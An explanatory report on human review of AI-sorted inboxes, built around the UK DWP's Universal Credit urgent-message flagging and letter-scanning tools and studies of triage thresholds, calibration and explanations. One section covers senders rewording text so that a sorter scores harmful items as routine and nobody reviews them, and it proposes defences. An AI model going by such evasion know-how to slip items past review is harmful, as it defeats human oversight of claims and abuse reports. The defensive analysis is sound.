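# Human review of AI-sorted inboxes: agreeing with, overriding and escalating automated classifications

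## What an AI-sorted inbox is and where people come in

An AI-sorted inbox is a queue of incoming messages, letters, calls or reports that software labels and puts in order before any person reads them. Hospitals sort patient messages this way, security teams sort alerts about possible intrusions, and online platforms sort the posts that users report. The software (the sorter) attaches a label such as "urgent" or "change of address". A person (the reviewer) then sees the item with its label and can accept the label, change it, or pass the item to somebody else. Organisations build these queues because more arrives than staff can read promptly and a few items cannot wait. They count on reviewers to catch the sorter's mistakes, but whether reviewers do so depends a good deal on how the organisation arranges the work.

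The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and pensions, runs several systems of roughly this kind. DWP's *Conversational Platform* describes one that handles phone calls according to what callers say when a recorded voice asks why they're calling. Another picks out child maintenance cases where payments may soon break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office, in *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, repeats DWP's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears.

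The most useful example is a system that flags urgent messages from people on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people below pension age who have a low income, are out of work or cannot work. It processes about 2 million messages a month, and its official transparency record, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, includes figures for how often the flags are right.

### One message, from arrival to outcome

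Universal Credit claimants write to DWP through the "journal", a message page in their online account. Before sending a message, they must pick a category, which determines who receives it. According to DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, "Payments" and "Service issues" messages go to a case manager, while "Appointments" messages go to a work coach. Staff who cannot act on a message redirect it by changing its category. A claimant writing to say that she has to leave her flat and has nowhere to sleep therefore does the first round of sorting herself, and a wrong pick can delay her message whatever the software does next.

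Then the sorter scores the text. It searches for particular words and phrases, and each one it finds adds a weight to a running total. A logistic regression, which is a standard statistical formula for turning such a total into a probability, does the rest:

probability of urgency = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + …))

Here b is a baseline and each w is the weight of a phrase found in the message. DWP does not publish the weights, so this example uses invented values. With a baseline of −5 and weights of 3.5 for "nowhere to sleep" and 1 for "tonight", a message containing both phrases totals −0.5, which gives a probability of 38%. If the woman types "nowere to sleep tonight" and the search pattern does not allow for the misspelling, the total drops to −4 and the probability to under 2%. DWP lists non-standard spelling among the tool's known risks. The tool also considers only the message itself,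 and DWP accepts this limit because it reduces the amount of sensitive information the tool processes.

If the probability is above a threshold that DWP has chosen, the software flags the message as urgent and shows that the model applied the flag. Otherwise, it adds no flag. Case managers periodically look through a dashboard of their caseload, where flagged messages appear in red.

The red flag has no effect until someone opens the dashboard. Claimants can write at any hour, but DWP staff reply only in office hours, so the Thursday evening message waits until Friday morning at best. That is still an improvement on the old process, in which experienced case managers added the flags by hand and which took more than 24 hours.

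Next a case manager reads the message and decides what to do. For a claimant who writes about suicide or self-harm, DWP's *Suicide or self-harm* sets out a "Six Point Plan". It begins with taking the statement seriously and calling in a colleague, and ends with a review of the incident. Any member of staff can ring the emergency services at once if there is an immediate threat to life.

Even when a message is labelled correctly, things can go wrong for the claimant well after it is sorted. DWP's *Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24* covers 87 internal reviews of cases in which a customer died or came to serious harm and someone suggested that the department had contributed. Of these, 54 involved Universal Credit. In one review, a customer messaged to say they were suicidal and staff did not take appropriate action. In another, a customer wrote threatening self-harm, staff did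 not follow the Six Point Plan, and a decision-maker ruled on a sanction (a cut in benefit) without considering the customer's mental health. DWP does not state whether the flagging tool had processed either message, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool missed them or staff did not act on a red flag.

Another review concerned a claimant who had entered suicidal thoughts in a "to-do", an online task that claimants fill in. In response, DWP asked whether its systems could automatically detect such statements in to-dos. A sorter covers only the channels it is connected to, but staff also have a duty to respond to what people write in the others.

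### Agree, override, escalate

A reviewer agrees with the sorter by leaving its label in place and treating the item accordingly. A case manager might do this by answering a message flagged in red first, or by leaving an unflagged message until the afternoon. The second is far more common because most messages carry no flag. DWP describes controls for adding and removing a flag but mentions none for confirming that a message is ordinary. Without such a control, an unflagged message would look the same in the data whether a case manager weighed it carefully or barely glanced at it.

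An override is a change to the sorter's label or priority. It can remove a flag or add one, and these are quite different tasks. When a case manager removes a flag, its red colour has already drawn their attention to the message. To add a flag, they have to notice, unprompted, something serious in a message that looks like all the others in the list. Under the DWP guidance, messages that raise concerns about a claimant's wellbeing should flag automatically, and staff must highlight the risk in any that have not. Staff flags are also used to retrain the model.

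Escalation means passing an item to someone with more authority, expertise or time. DWP requires staff to discuss a written declaration of suicidal intent with the team leader. If an underlying problem remains after staff complete the Six Point Plan, they refer the case to an Advanced Customer Support Senior Leader, whose role is to support vulnerable claimants. Reviewers can escalate a message whether they agree with the sorter or override it. A team leader may receive both correctly flagged messages and ones the sorter missed, so the number of escalations is a poor guide to how often the sorter was wrong.

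### A second system, for letters

DWP also uses software to sort "whitemail", its term for paper post that it has no automatic rules for handling, which is roughly everything except its own forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools that process about 25,000 scanned documents a day. Software first turns each scan into text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. The Vulnerability Scanner then looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, under eight themes such as financial hardship or domestic abuse. Documents with such signs go on a daily list, with the theme and a reference number that staff can use to find the original. The second tool labels the rest by subject, such as "change of address", so that they reach the right benefit team.

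Journal flags go straight to the case manager who will answer the message, but the list of vulnerable letter-writers goes first to an analytics team. That team assesses the list and relays cases to the benefit teams or to specialist support, while ordinary casework continues. A correct flag must therefore pass through two groups of people before anyone helps. Letter-writers may not know about this process. Toth (2025) reported in *AI use for welfare system in doubt* that, according to an internal DWP assessment, they "do not need to know about their involvement". Meagan Levin of the charity Turn2us objected to DWP processing medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent.

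Both systems use models far simpler than the language models of 2026. The journal system uses logistic regression, which long predates modern AI. The letter tools use BART-large-mnli, a version of a model that researchers at Facebook AI introduced in 2019, with about 406 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It turns each theme into a statement, such as "this letter is about financial hardship", and estimates whether the letter's text implies it. DWP calls this a large language model, though it is small by current standards. DWP considered large language models for the journal but does not currently use them there. The two records are dated 30 October and 27 November 2025. There appear to be no later versions, though either system could have changed without a new record. DWP has published no precision or recall for the letter tools, so calculations are possible only for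 the journal system.

### Four ways to divide the reading

People can read every message, in the order the sorter suggests. The journal system works this way. DWP states that case managers still review all unflagged messages as part of their normal work, and the trade news site PublicTechnology describes the same arrangement. The sorter affects how soon someone reads a message, not whether they read it, so if it misses an urgent message, the harm comes from the delay.

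Alternatively, people read only what the sorter flags, so nobody reads an urgent item that it fails to flag. DWP is running a similar trial on Universal Credit claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* explains that a machine learning model helps choose which claims staff will check for incorrect payments. DWP says a member of staff will always make the decision on the selected cases. This safeguards those claimants, but it cannot reveal errors in claims that were not selected.

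A third option is to send people only the uncertain items and let the software act alone on those with very high or very low scores. In a hypothetical version of the journal system, messages scoring above 90% would go straight to a crisis team, those below 5% would receive an automatic reply, and case managers would read the rest. This saves a lot of reading if the scores are reliable, but the misspelt message about having nowhere to sleep, which scored under 2%, would get the automatic reply.

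In another arrangement, the software handles every item and staff check a sample, usually to find out how well it is working. These checks catch few of the individual mistakes, because a random sample of 1% will contain only about 1% of the urgent messages the software missed.

Real systems mix these arrangements. The letter scanner, for example, gives a short list to one team while all the post still goes through ordinary casework. An organisation can also drift from one arrangement to another without changing the software. If a case manager's workload grows until unflagged messages wait for a week, "everything, in the sorter's order" is now close to "only flagged items", even though the official description of the process is still accurate.

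### What the journal figures mean in messages

DWP reports precision of 15.3% and recall of 79.7% for 2024. Precision is the share of flagged items that needed attention. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of items needing attention that the sorter flagged. Converting these percentages into numbers of messages also requires the prevalence, which is the share of all incoming items that need attention.

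DWP does not publish what share of messages in the live journal are urgent, so we assume 1%. That is roughly the share in the data DWP used to develop the model, which held 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 others. But the others were a random sample, and the ratio is so close to one in a hundred that it may reflect the developers' choice as much as the true mix of messages.

At a prevalence of 1%, 20,000 of the 2 million messages a month are urgent. The sorter flags 79.7% of them, or 15,940, and misses 4,060. These correct flags make up 15.3% of all flags, so the sorter flags about 104,180 messages a month.

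| Messages per month (assuming 1% are urgent) | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15,940 | 88,240 | 104,180 |
| Not flagged | 4,060 | 1,891,760 | 1,895,820 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 2,000,000 |

The 88,240 flagged messages that were not urgent are false alarms. The 4,060 urgent messages without a flag are misses, about one in every 467 unflagged messages. Both counts depend on the assumed prevalence of urgent messages. There would be 2,030 misses (one in about 960 unflagged messages) at a prevalence of 0.5%, and 8,120 (one in about 221) at 2%.

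DWP remarks that low precision, here 15.3%, is to be expected for a rare outcome, and the table bears this out. The sorter wrongly flags only about 4.5% of the messages that are not urgent, but there are 99 of those for every urgent one, so most of the messages it flags are false alarms. If 10% of messages were urgent, the same sorter with the same error rates would have a precision of about 67%. Precision depends on the mix of messages as well as the sorter, so a figure from one inbox does not carry over to another.

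The flags are also far more informative than the raw percentage suggests. About 1% of all messages are urgent, compared with 15.3% of flagged messages. A flagged message is about 71 times as likely to be urgent as an unflagged one.

Overall accuracy, the share of all messages the sorter labels correctly, is close to useless here. It is about 95.4% in the example, but a sorter that never flagged anything would score 99%. This matters a little for DWP, which says it monitors "accuracy and precision" on a dashboard and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. If DWP means accuracy in this ordinary sense, neither number would give much warning of a rise in misses.

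Case managers are not much better placed to notice a miss. They see false alarms constantly, and each is flagged in red, so someone opens the message, finds a routine question about a payment, and can remove the flag. Across the service there are about 22 false alarms for every miss. The misses are scattered among nearly 1.9 million messages that were not flagged as urgent. A case manager who read 100 unflagged messages a day would come across about one miss every five working days, and would have to recognise it without any prompt. If they did not, the system would have no record of the error.

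DWP says staff will reply to missed messages through the usual process, and they probably get to most of them. But those messages still have to wait in that process, and DWP built the tool because a wait of more than 24 hours was too long for messages like these. The true number of misses could also be higher than the example implies, because the urgent labels used to develop the model came only from messages that contained certain key words.

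## How the AI decides which items a person sees

A lower threshold for the journal's red flags would catch some of the estimated 4,060 urgent messages that the sorter misses each month, but would add to the 88,240 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed message does, how much work a review takes, and how often the reviewer recognizes an urgent message.

### A threshold from three numbers

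Suppose an item has probability p of needing attention. Let C be the cost of having a person review it, M the cost of a miss, and r the reviewer's error-catch rate (the share of the sorter's wrong labels that they correct when shown them). If nobody reviews the item, the expected cost is pM. If somebody does, the organisation pays C for certain, and it still suffers the miss when the item mattered and the reviewer didn't notice. Review is the cheaper choice when

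C + p(1 − r)M < pM

which rearranges to

p > C / (M × r)

If missing an item that matters costs 100 times as much as a review, a reviewer who catches every such item should see any item with more than a 1% chance of mattering. One who catches half should see only items above 2%, and one who catches a tenth only items above 10%. The threshold rises as the catch rate falls because a review costs the same whether or not it succeeds. Real reviewers miss some items, sometimes many, and improving their catch rate is often a better use of money than moving the threshold.

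The claimant who typed "nowere to sleep tonight" scored 1.8% under the invented weights. Her message goes to a person if the reviewer is perfect, but not if the reviewer catches only half of what a perfect one would.

M, the harm from a miss, is a judgement that the formula cannot supply, but the formula can show what judgement a given threshold implies. About one in 467 unflagged journal messages is urgent, so moving a typical one up the queue is worthwhile only if M is more than 467 times C, the burden of the review, or 934 times if the reviewer catches half of the urgent messages. That seems easily true for a message about suicide but may not be for one about a late rent payment. DWP's case managers have to answer these messages anyway, so C here is only the burden of reading one message sooner and another later.

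Reviewers also raise false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly acts on a share f of ordinary items, at a cost F each time, the threshold becomes (C + fF) / (rM + fF). If f is 5% and F is 20, the threshold for a reviewer who never misses anything rises from 1% to about 2%. All of this assumes that a reviewer is free, which is often false when staff numbers are fixed.

### Two thresholds and the reject option

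Some items are so likely to be urgent that asking a person to confirm it only delays the response. If an item is urgent with probability p, acting on it automatically has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, where F is the loss from acting on an ordinary item. A perfect review has a loss of C, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 1 − C/F. If F is 20 times C, this upper threshold is 95%. The software then accepts items with a probability below 1% as ordinary, flags and automatically acts on those above 95%, and sends the rest to a person.

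The reject option, which lets a classifier leave an item for a person to label, comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and published the theory in 1957 and 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of t, the machine should reject an item whenever the most likely label has a probability below 1 − t. With two possible labels and t = 0.1, it rejects every item whose probability of having a given label is between 10% and 90%. This band is symmetrical because all mistakes carry the same penalty. In an inbox, a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm, so the lower threshold is very close to zero.

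Chow gives every rejection a fixed cost, which in effect assumes that whoever takes over gets the answer right. But a reviewer who dismisses half of the urgent items will also dismiss half of those the sorter was nearly sure about. Allowing for such errors lowers the upper threshold considerably, to (F − C) / (F + (1 − r)M), which is 27% with these costs. This reviewer should see items with a 2% to 27% chance of being urgent. Above 27%, the organisation does better to act on the flag without review.

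### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The p in these formulas is a real frequency, so the sorter's scores need to be calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the items it scores at 2% turn out to matter. Suppose 10,000 messages score 0.5%. If the score is right, 50 of them matter, and leaving them all unread costs 5,000, compared with 10,000 for reviewing them. If 3% really matter, leaving them unread costs 30,000. The decision to leave them unread would then be wrong even if the sorter had ranked every message correctly, because the rule compares the score with a fixed number.

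An organisation can label a sample of items by hand and choose a cutoff score at which recall, the share of urgent items caught, is high enough. It can also use the sample to correct the scores. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve that converts raw scores into probabilities based on observed frequencies. Both the cutoff and the correction need a sample with enough urgent items, and both become less reliable when the mix of items changes.

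If the true share of urgent messages in the journal system is 0.5%, rather than the 1% in DWP's development data, and urgent messages look the same as before, the message that scored 38% has a real probability of being urgent of about 23%. Its place in the queue does not change, but anyone applying a cost-based threshold to its score would be using the wrong probability.

### Confidence from a language model

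The journal's logistic regression gives a probability for each item, but a language model produces text, so an organisation that sorts with one has to measure confidence some other way.

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number along with the label. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models this way, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) than calibrated random guessing. Small models are worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. When almost every label comes with the same number, a threshold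 can't separate the items a person should review from the rest.

A model's self-reported confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier evaluations as finding that models are systematically overconfident, that the prompt has a large effect, and that no way of asking is always best. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models' confidence scores varied less across different wordings. Still, a team that rewrites its prompt should probably assume that its old threshold no longer holds.

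Where the provider allows it, software can instead read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether this works better than asking the model how confident it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the better method can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical.

Another approach is to run the same item through the model several times and see how often it gives the same label. This takes more computation, and the results are coarse. Four runs can only give shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which don't show whether an item is above a 1% threshold. Repetition also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) says that combining repetition with the model's stated confidence can help where prompting alone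 does not reliably fix overconfidence.

Averaging a model's stated confidence over several runs can still leave a large gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a model four times on most questions, chose the most common answer and averaged the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. The average gap was 17.6 percentage points on one group of questions and 30.5 on questions outside the domain of the model's training data. Retraining the model cut these gaps to 9.7 and 18.2 points. These averages cover all levels of confidence, so they do not measure the gap when confidence is near 1%, where an inbox needs precision most.

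The remaining option is to run each message through two different models and trust the label when they agree. If each model misses 20% of urgent messages and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will be missed by both. If they miss the same messages, the figure stays at 20%.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) simulates a workflow in which software accepts a label for a patient's question if both models in a pair give it, and otherwise passes the question to a person. The models, small or inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, sorted 300 questions that patients had sent to a medical website into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Across five pairs of models, 32% to 43% of questions went to people.

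When both models chose "self-care", they were right 91% to 98% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for routine visits, 45% to 56% for emergencies and 24% to 27% for "urgent". All the models had the same instruction to choose the more severe label if unsure between two, which may partly explain their agreement on "urgent". The mix of questions also affects these figures, since nearly half were actually self-care and only 12% were urgent.

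Accepting every agreed label would therefore be unsafe. An organisation could instead accept only the agreed self-care labels, which made up 47 to 75 of the 300 questions, depending on the pair of models. The most cautious pair got one of its 47 wrong, and the pair that accepted 75 got seven wrong. People would still have to read the other 75% to 84% of the questions. The error counts are also uncertain, because two researchers decided the correct labels without a clinician. They started from labels proposed by another language model and changed 38% of them.

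### Two thousand messages from Medicaid patients

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used real messages and much stronger reference labels. They took 2,000 texts from 1,679 patients in three US states, all on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing the tools' results or, at first, one another's labels. Their initial agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreements were settled by majority vote, and a senior physician decided any that remained. The physicians found a hazard, such as an overdose or a worsening mental health problem, in 165 messages, or 8.2%.

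The thirteen tools included keyword rules, a logistic regression, a decision support system already in use, and three large commercial language models instructed to put safety first and lean towards escalation. Under targets set before the study, a tool needed a recall of at least 0.80 to work with clinicians reviewing whatever it flagged. To work without a physician, it also needed a specificity of at least 0.80, meaning it left at least 80% of ordinary messages unflagged.

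| Tool or combination | Recall | Specificity | Share of messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.297 | 0.871 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.321 | 0.863 | 15% |
| Best balanced single tool | 0.594 | 0.592 | 42% |
| At least 3 of the 13 tools flag | 0.685 | 0.575 | 45% |
| Logistic regression, low threshold | 0.855 | 0.282 | 73% |
| At least 2 of the 13 tools flag | 0.939 | 0.128 | 88% |

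Nothing Basu and colleagues tried reached 0.80 on both measures, including 217 ways of pooling the tools and 156 two-stage sequences in which both stages had to flag a message. Two arrangements met the target for use with clinicians. The logistic regression sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and missed 12 hazards. The rule requiring flags from at least two tools sent 878 and missed 5.

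The last column of the table can be used to compare the sorting with random selection. The logistic regression caught 85.5% of the hazards, whereas choosing the same share of messages (73%) at random would catch about 73%. The two-tool rule caught 93.9%, compared with about 88% if the same number of messages were chosen at random. These gains are small, and a clinic might reasonably decide to read every message.

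The review formula supports the same conclusion. The two-tool rule left 244 messages unread, of which 10 (4.1%) were hazards. If a missed hazard is weighted 100 times as heavily as a review, and the reviewer is perfect, a person should read any message with more than a 1% chance of being a hazard, so clinicians should have read all 244. Leaving them unread makes sense only if a miss is weighted less than about 24 times as heavily as a review. The deployed system was trained with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. Because the group contained only 10 hazards, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

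The share of messages that were hazards rose with the number of tools that flagged them, from 4.1% with no flags or one to 6% with two or three, 13% with four to six, and 25% with seven or more. The proposed workflow would automatically escalate messages with seven or more flags, although three-quarters of them were false alarms. Adding a model did not always catch more hazards. Gemini flagged almost nothing that Claude had not, so counting a flag from either model gave the same recall as using Claude alone.

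Such capable models did surprisingly badly on hazards that physicians could agree about. They did much better on 41 scenarios written by physicians, where Claude's recall was 0.815. That rose to 1.000 when the researchers supplied eight similar labelled messages with each scenario, but adding such examples lowered Claude's recall on the real messages to 0.218. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. A clinic that tested either model with these examples, but only on the written scenarios, would have concluded that it caught every hazard.

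Basu and colleagues attribute much of this to how the patients write. Real messages used simpler language and far more colloquialisms than the scenarios, but fewer abbreviations. They may be right, but the study tried only one safety prompt per model, and the language models returned a yes or no instead of a probability. The researchers could lower the threshold for the logistic regression until it caught 85.5% of hazards. They could not adjust Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini in this way, so the results do not show how well these models could screen messages if deliberately made oversensitive.

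The results have several other limits. The researchers removed messages purely about appointments, bills or repeat prescriptions, so a full inbox would contain more easy items and probably allow larger savings. The patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally. The tools processed each message without the conversation around it. The researchers say they chose no threshold using the test messages, but the low threshold for the logistic regression appears to come from a search across those messages, which would somewhat inflate its result.

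The scores were also visibly miscalibrated on the test messages, even after Platt scaling. Basu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the validation messages and the real population. But they split the messages at random across the same three years, so the small size of the validation set (710 messages) may be as much the cause.

No clinician reviewed a queue in this study either. A recall of 0.939 means 93.9% of hazards would reach a reviewer. If reviewers noticed half of those, the workflow would catch about 47% of all hazards.

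The study's authors also have an interest in the outcome, as they include staff of Waymark, a company that provides care management to Medicaid patients. Four of them had already published work from Waymark on AI for this kind of care, in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025). Such ties can include a financial stake. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, another Waymark study, discloses that all but one of its authors were employees with salaries and stock options, and that the company stood to benefit from the algorithms.

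The main result is unfavorable to the company, since one version of the deployed system caught only 4 of the 165 hazards. The recommendation is slightly more favorable: use the deployed controller or an equivalent high-recall classifier as the screen, even though an ordinary logistic regression met the target with the fewest alerts.

### Why the savings differ so much

*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) describes a sorter that judges whether a contract clause is evidence of compliance with a given rule. Clauses that score between two thresholds go to human review. Atri used a validation set to choose the pair of thresholds that decided the most clauses automatically with an error rate of at most 2%. On new clauses, one version of the sorter decided 98.6% automatically. Another, trained to treat each relevant clause as 200 times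 more important, decided 96.6%.

| Study and rule | Share of items that need attention | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Atri, error rate of at most 2% on validation data | 0.6% | 1.4% to 3.4% |
| Zhou and Li, accept any agreed label | 21% | 32% to 43% |
| Zhou and Li, accept agreed self-care only | 21% | 75% to 84% |
| Basu and colleagues, recall of at least 0.85 | 8.2% | 73% |
| Basu and colleagues, at least two tools flag | 8.2% | 88% |

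(For Zhou and Li, "need attention" means urgent or emergency. For Atri, it means that the clause is relevant to the rule.)

Much of the difference comes from the standard each study used for acceptable performance. Only 0.6% of Atri's clauses were relevant, so software that called every clause irrelevant would be wrong 0.6% of the time and need no human review. It would meet a 2% error limit while missing every relevant clause. The two versions had error rates of 1.15% and 3.18% on the clauses they decided. Both rates were higher than 0.6%, and the second exceeded the limit. Each was also slightly higher than the same model's error rate on all clauses with a single threshold and no human review. Atri acknowledges that the review band did not reduce overall error. The 97% saving is a real reduction in the number of clauses people review, but it is very little evidence of safety.

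Software that flags nothing can meet any limit on overall errors that is higher than the share of items that matter. On the Medicaid messages, such software would have an error rate of 8.2% and take no clinician time, so it would meet a 10% limit but not Atri's 2% limit. Basu and colleagues required high recall instead, which is much of the reason the review load was so large.

Atri's legal sorter was also far better at telling items apart, so the standard does not explain everything. Given one item that needed attention and one that did not, it scored the right one higher about 98% of the time. The Medicaid tools that produced scores did so between 50% and 61% of the time, where 50% is no better than chance. With scores that poor, a threshold low enough to catch most hazards also catches most of the other items.

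It would be better to have people read the clauses that Atri's sorter flags. At a single threshold, the version that gave extra weight to relevant clauses had a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 17.4%. If 0.6% of clauses are relevant, people would read about 3.4% of all clauses, roughly the same workload as the sorter's review band, and would see nearly every relevant one. The journal sorter also does well by this measure, flagging about 5% of messages to reach a recall of 79.7%, though the key words in its urgent examples may have made the task easier than it looks. Anyone promising savings in a new inbox would first need to know how well the sorter separates relevant items from the rest in that inbox, at a recall the organisation can accept.

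### When senders try to influence the label

The mistakes described so far are accidental, but some senders will try to change the sorter's score, which it calculates from the text they write. They may want a faster reply, or want a fraudulent claim or an abusive post to look routine. Attempts to get a faster reply are often innocent. A claimant who has learned that certain subjects get a quick answer may mention them sooner.

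Making an item look urgent adds false alarms and pushes other people's messages down the queue, but a reviewer still sees the item. Making it look routine is more dangerous, because routing by confidence sends people the items that the sorter is unsure about. An item disguised as routine falls below the lower threshold, and nobody reads it. Calibration offers little protection because it describes how often the sorter was right about past items, most of which were not disguised. Suppose 10,000 items score 0.5% and 50 of them matter. If 200 disguised items that matter join them with the same score, about 2.5% of the group now matters, five times what the score implies.

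Running the model again may repeat the mistake, and a second model that reads the same text may make it too. An organisation that expects senders to try to manipulate the sorter needs to select some items for review in ways that the sender's wording cannot affect, such as by payment size or at random. A high-value claim can then go to a person even when the sorter gives it a score close to zero.

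## What the AI tells the reviewer

A reviewer who opens an item sees the sorter's label and often something more, such as a score, a reason, a summary or a highlighted passage. These additions save time, but they also steer the reviewer towards some of the evidence and away from the rest, which affects how many of the sorter's mistakes the reviewer can catch.

### What each addition can hide

Case managers have to read the message to judge a bare label, such as the journal's red flag. This is slow, but it means they see all the evidence. However, the label doesn't show how close the decision was, so an unflagged message that scored just below the threshold looks the same as a routine one about a new phone number.

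A score would show the difference, and a case manager might read more carefully at 38% than at 2%, but it wouldn't show which words matter. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but their decisions no more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score.

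A reviewer can compare the reason for a classification with the message. For the journal's logistic regression, the exact reason is the phrases it found and their weights. A case manager who saw "tonight, +1" beside a message about having "nowere to sleep tonight" could tell that the software had missed the misspelt phrase.

The reason a language model gives for a label is also generated text, and it may have little to do with what produced the label. Palod and colleagues had one model write justifications for another model's answers. People rated these justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the answering model's own reasoning text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that models often state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as facts. Reviewers therefore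 can't rely on the wording of a reason to tell whether it is true.

Highlighting keeps the reviewer reading the original text, but marking only the evidence for the label draws attention away from everything else. Marking the places where the model's confidence is low may work better. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a lab study in which highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors.

A summary can do the most damage because it can replace the message. Suppose a case manager reading full messages would recognise 80% of the urgent ones that the sorter missed, and a summary keeps the decisive sentence in 90% of those. A case manager who reads only summaries will catch at most 72%. The figure could be much lower if the same model writes the label and the summary, since it may well leave out a sentence that it gave little weight when labelling. If the summary keeps the decisive sentence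 in only half of the missed messages, the catch rate falls to 40%, and reading the summaries more carefully won't recover the omitted sentences. A summary shown above the full message is safer, provided people still read the message.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Even before language models were widely used, researchers had reason to doubt that explaining an AI's recommendations helps people make better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people three kinds of task with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

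Palod and colleagues tested language models' explanations on people who could follow an argument but mostly couldn't check the answer. They recruited high school graduates and showed each one eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different beside the answers.

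| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, but their results are more favorable to these explanations than that suggests. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but participants were randomly assigned to groups, so knowledge should have been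 equally limited in the other groups.

The last column matters most for catching a sorter's mistakes. People rejected 46% of wrong answers when they saw nothing else, 42% when they saw a one-sided argument and 53% when they saw both sides. So one-sided arguments, the usual kind of explanation, did not help people catch errors. Seeing both sides may have helped, but the evidence is thin because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a gap of seven answers could easily be chance.

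*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its prediction scored 48.5%, and those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. Most of that gain came from accepting correct predictions, and the scores imply that people who saw explanations accepted more than 87% of them. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations answered correctly less than half the time, but this was still better than the 27.5% for people who saw the prediction alone.

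Showing the AI's probabilities didn't help on the same questions. People became more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling when to doubt it. They recovered from more of its errors (35%) but agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, and their overall score was 47%.

### Is the explanation easier to check than the task?

Explanations may help only when checking them is easier than doing the task, which would reconcile these results. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose work Palod and colleagues cite, similarly argue that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the advice. LSAT questions fit this proposal well because the answer depends on a short printed passage, so a reader can compare an explanation with the text line by line.

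The results on exam problems support the proposal less clearly. Participants who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and no better with one, as the proposal predicts. But those who said they could not solve the problem also improved, from 46.7% to between 51% and 59%, depending on the explanation. They could hardly have checked the physics, but they may have noticed when an explanation made no sense. When people rated the model's reasoning text unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% of them correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and were right 56% of the time. These subgroups are small, but "only when checking is easier" looks too strong. Easy checking helps a lot, but an explanation that makes no sense can also warn someone who can't do the task.

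Reviewing an inbox is more like taking the LSAT than the physics exam, because most of the evidence is in the message. But the proposal implies that explanations will help more with false alarms than with misses. A reviewer can check "Flagged because it mentions having nowhere to sleep" in seconds, but can only check "Not flagged because it contains nothing urgent" by reading the entire message, which they would have had to do without the explanation.

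### When nobody asked about the danger

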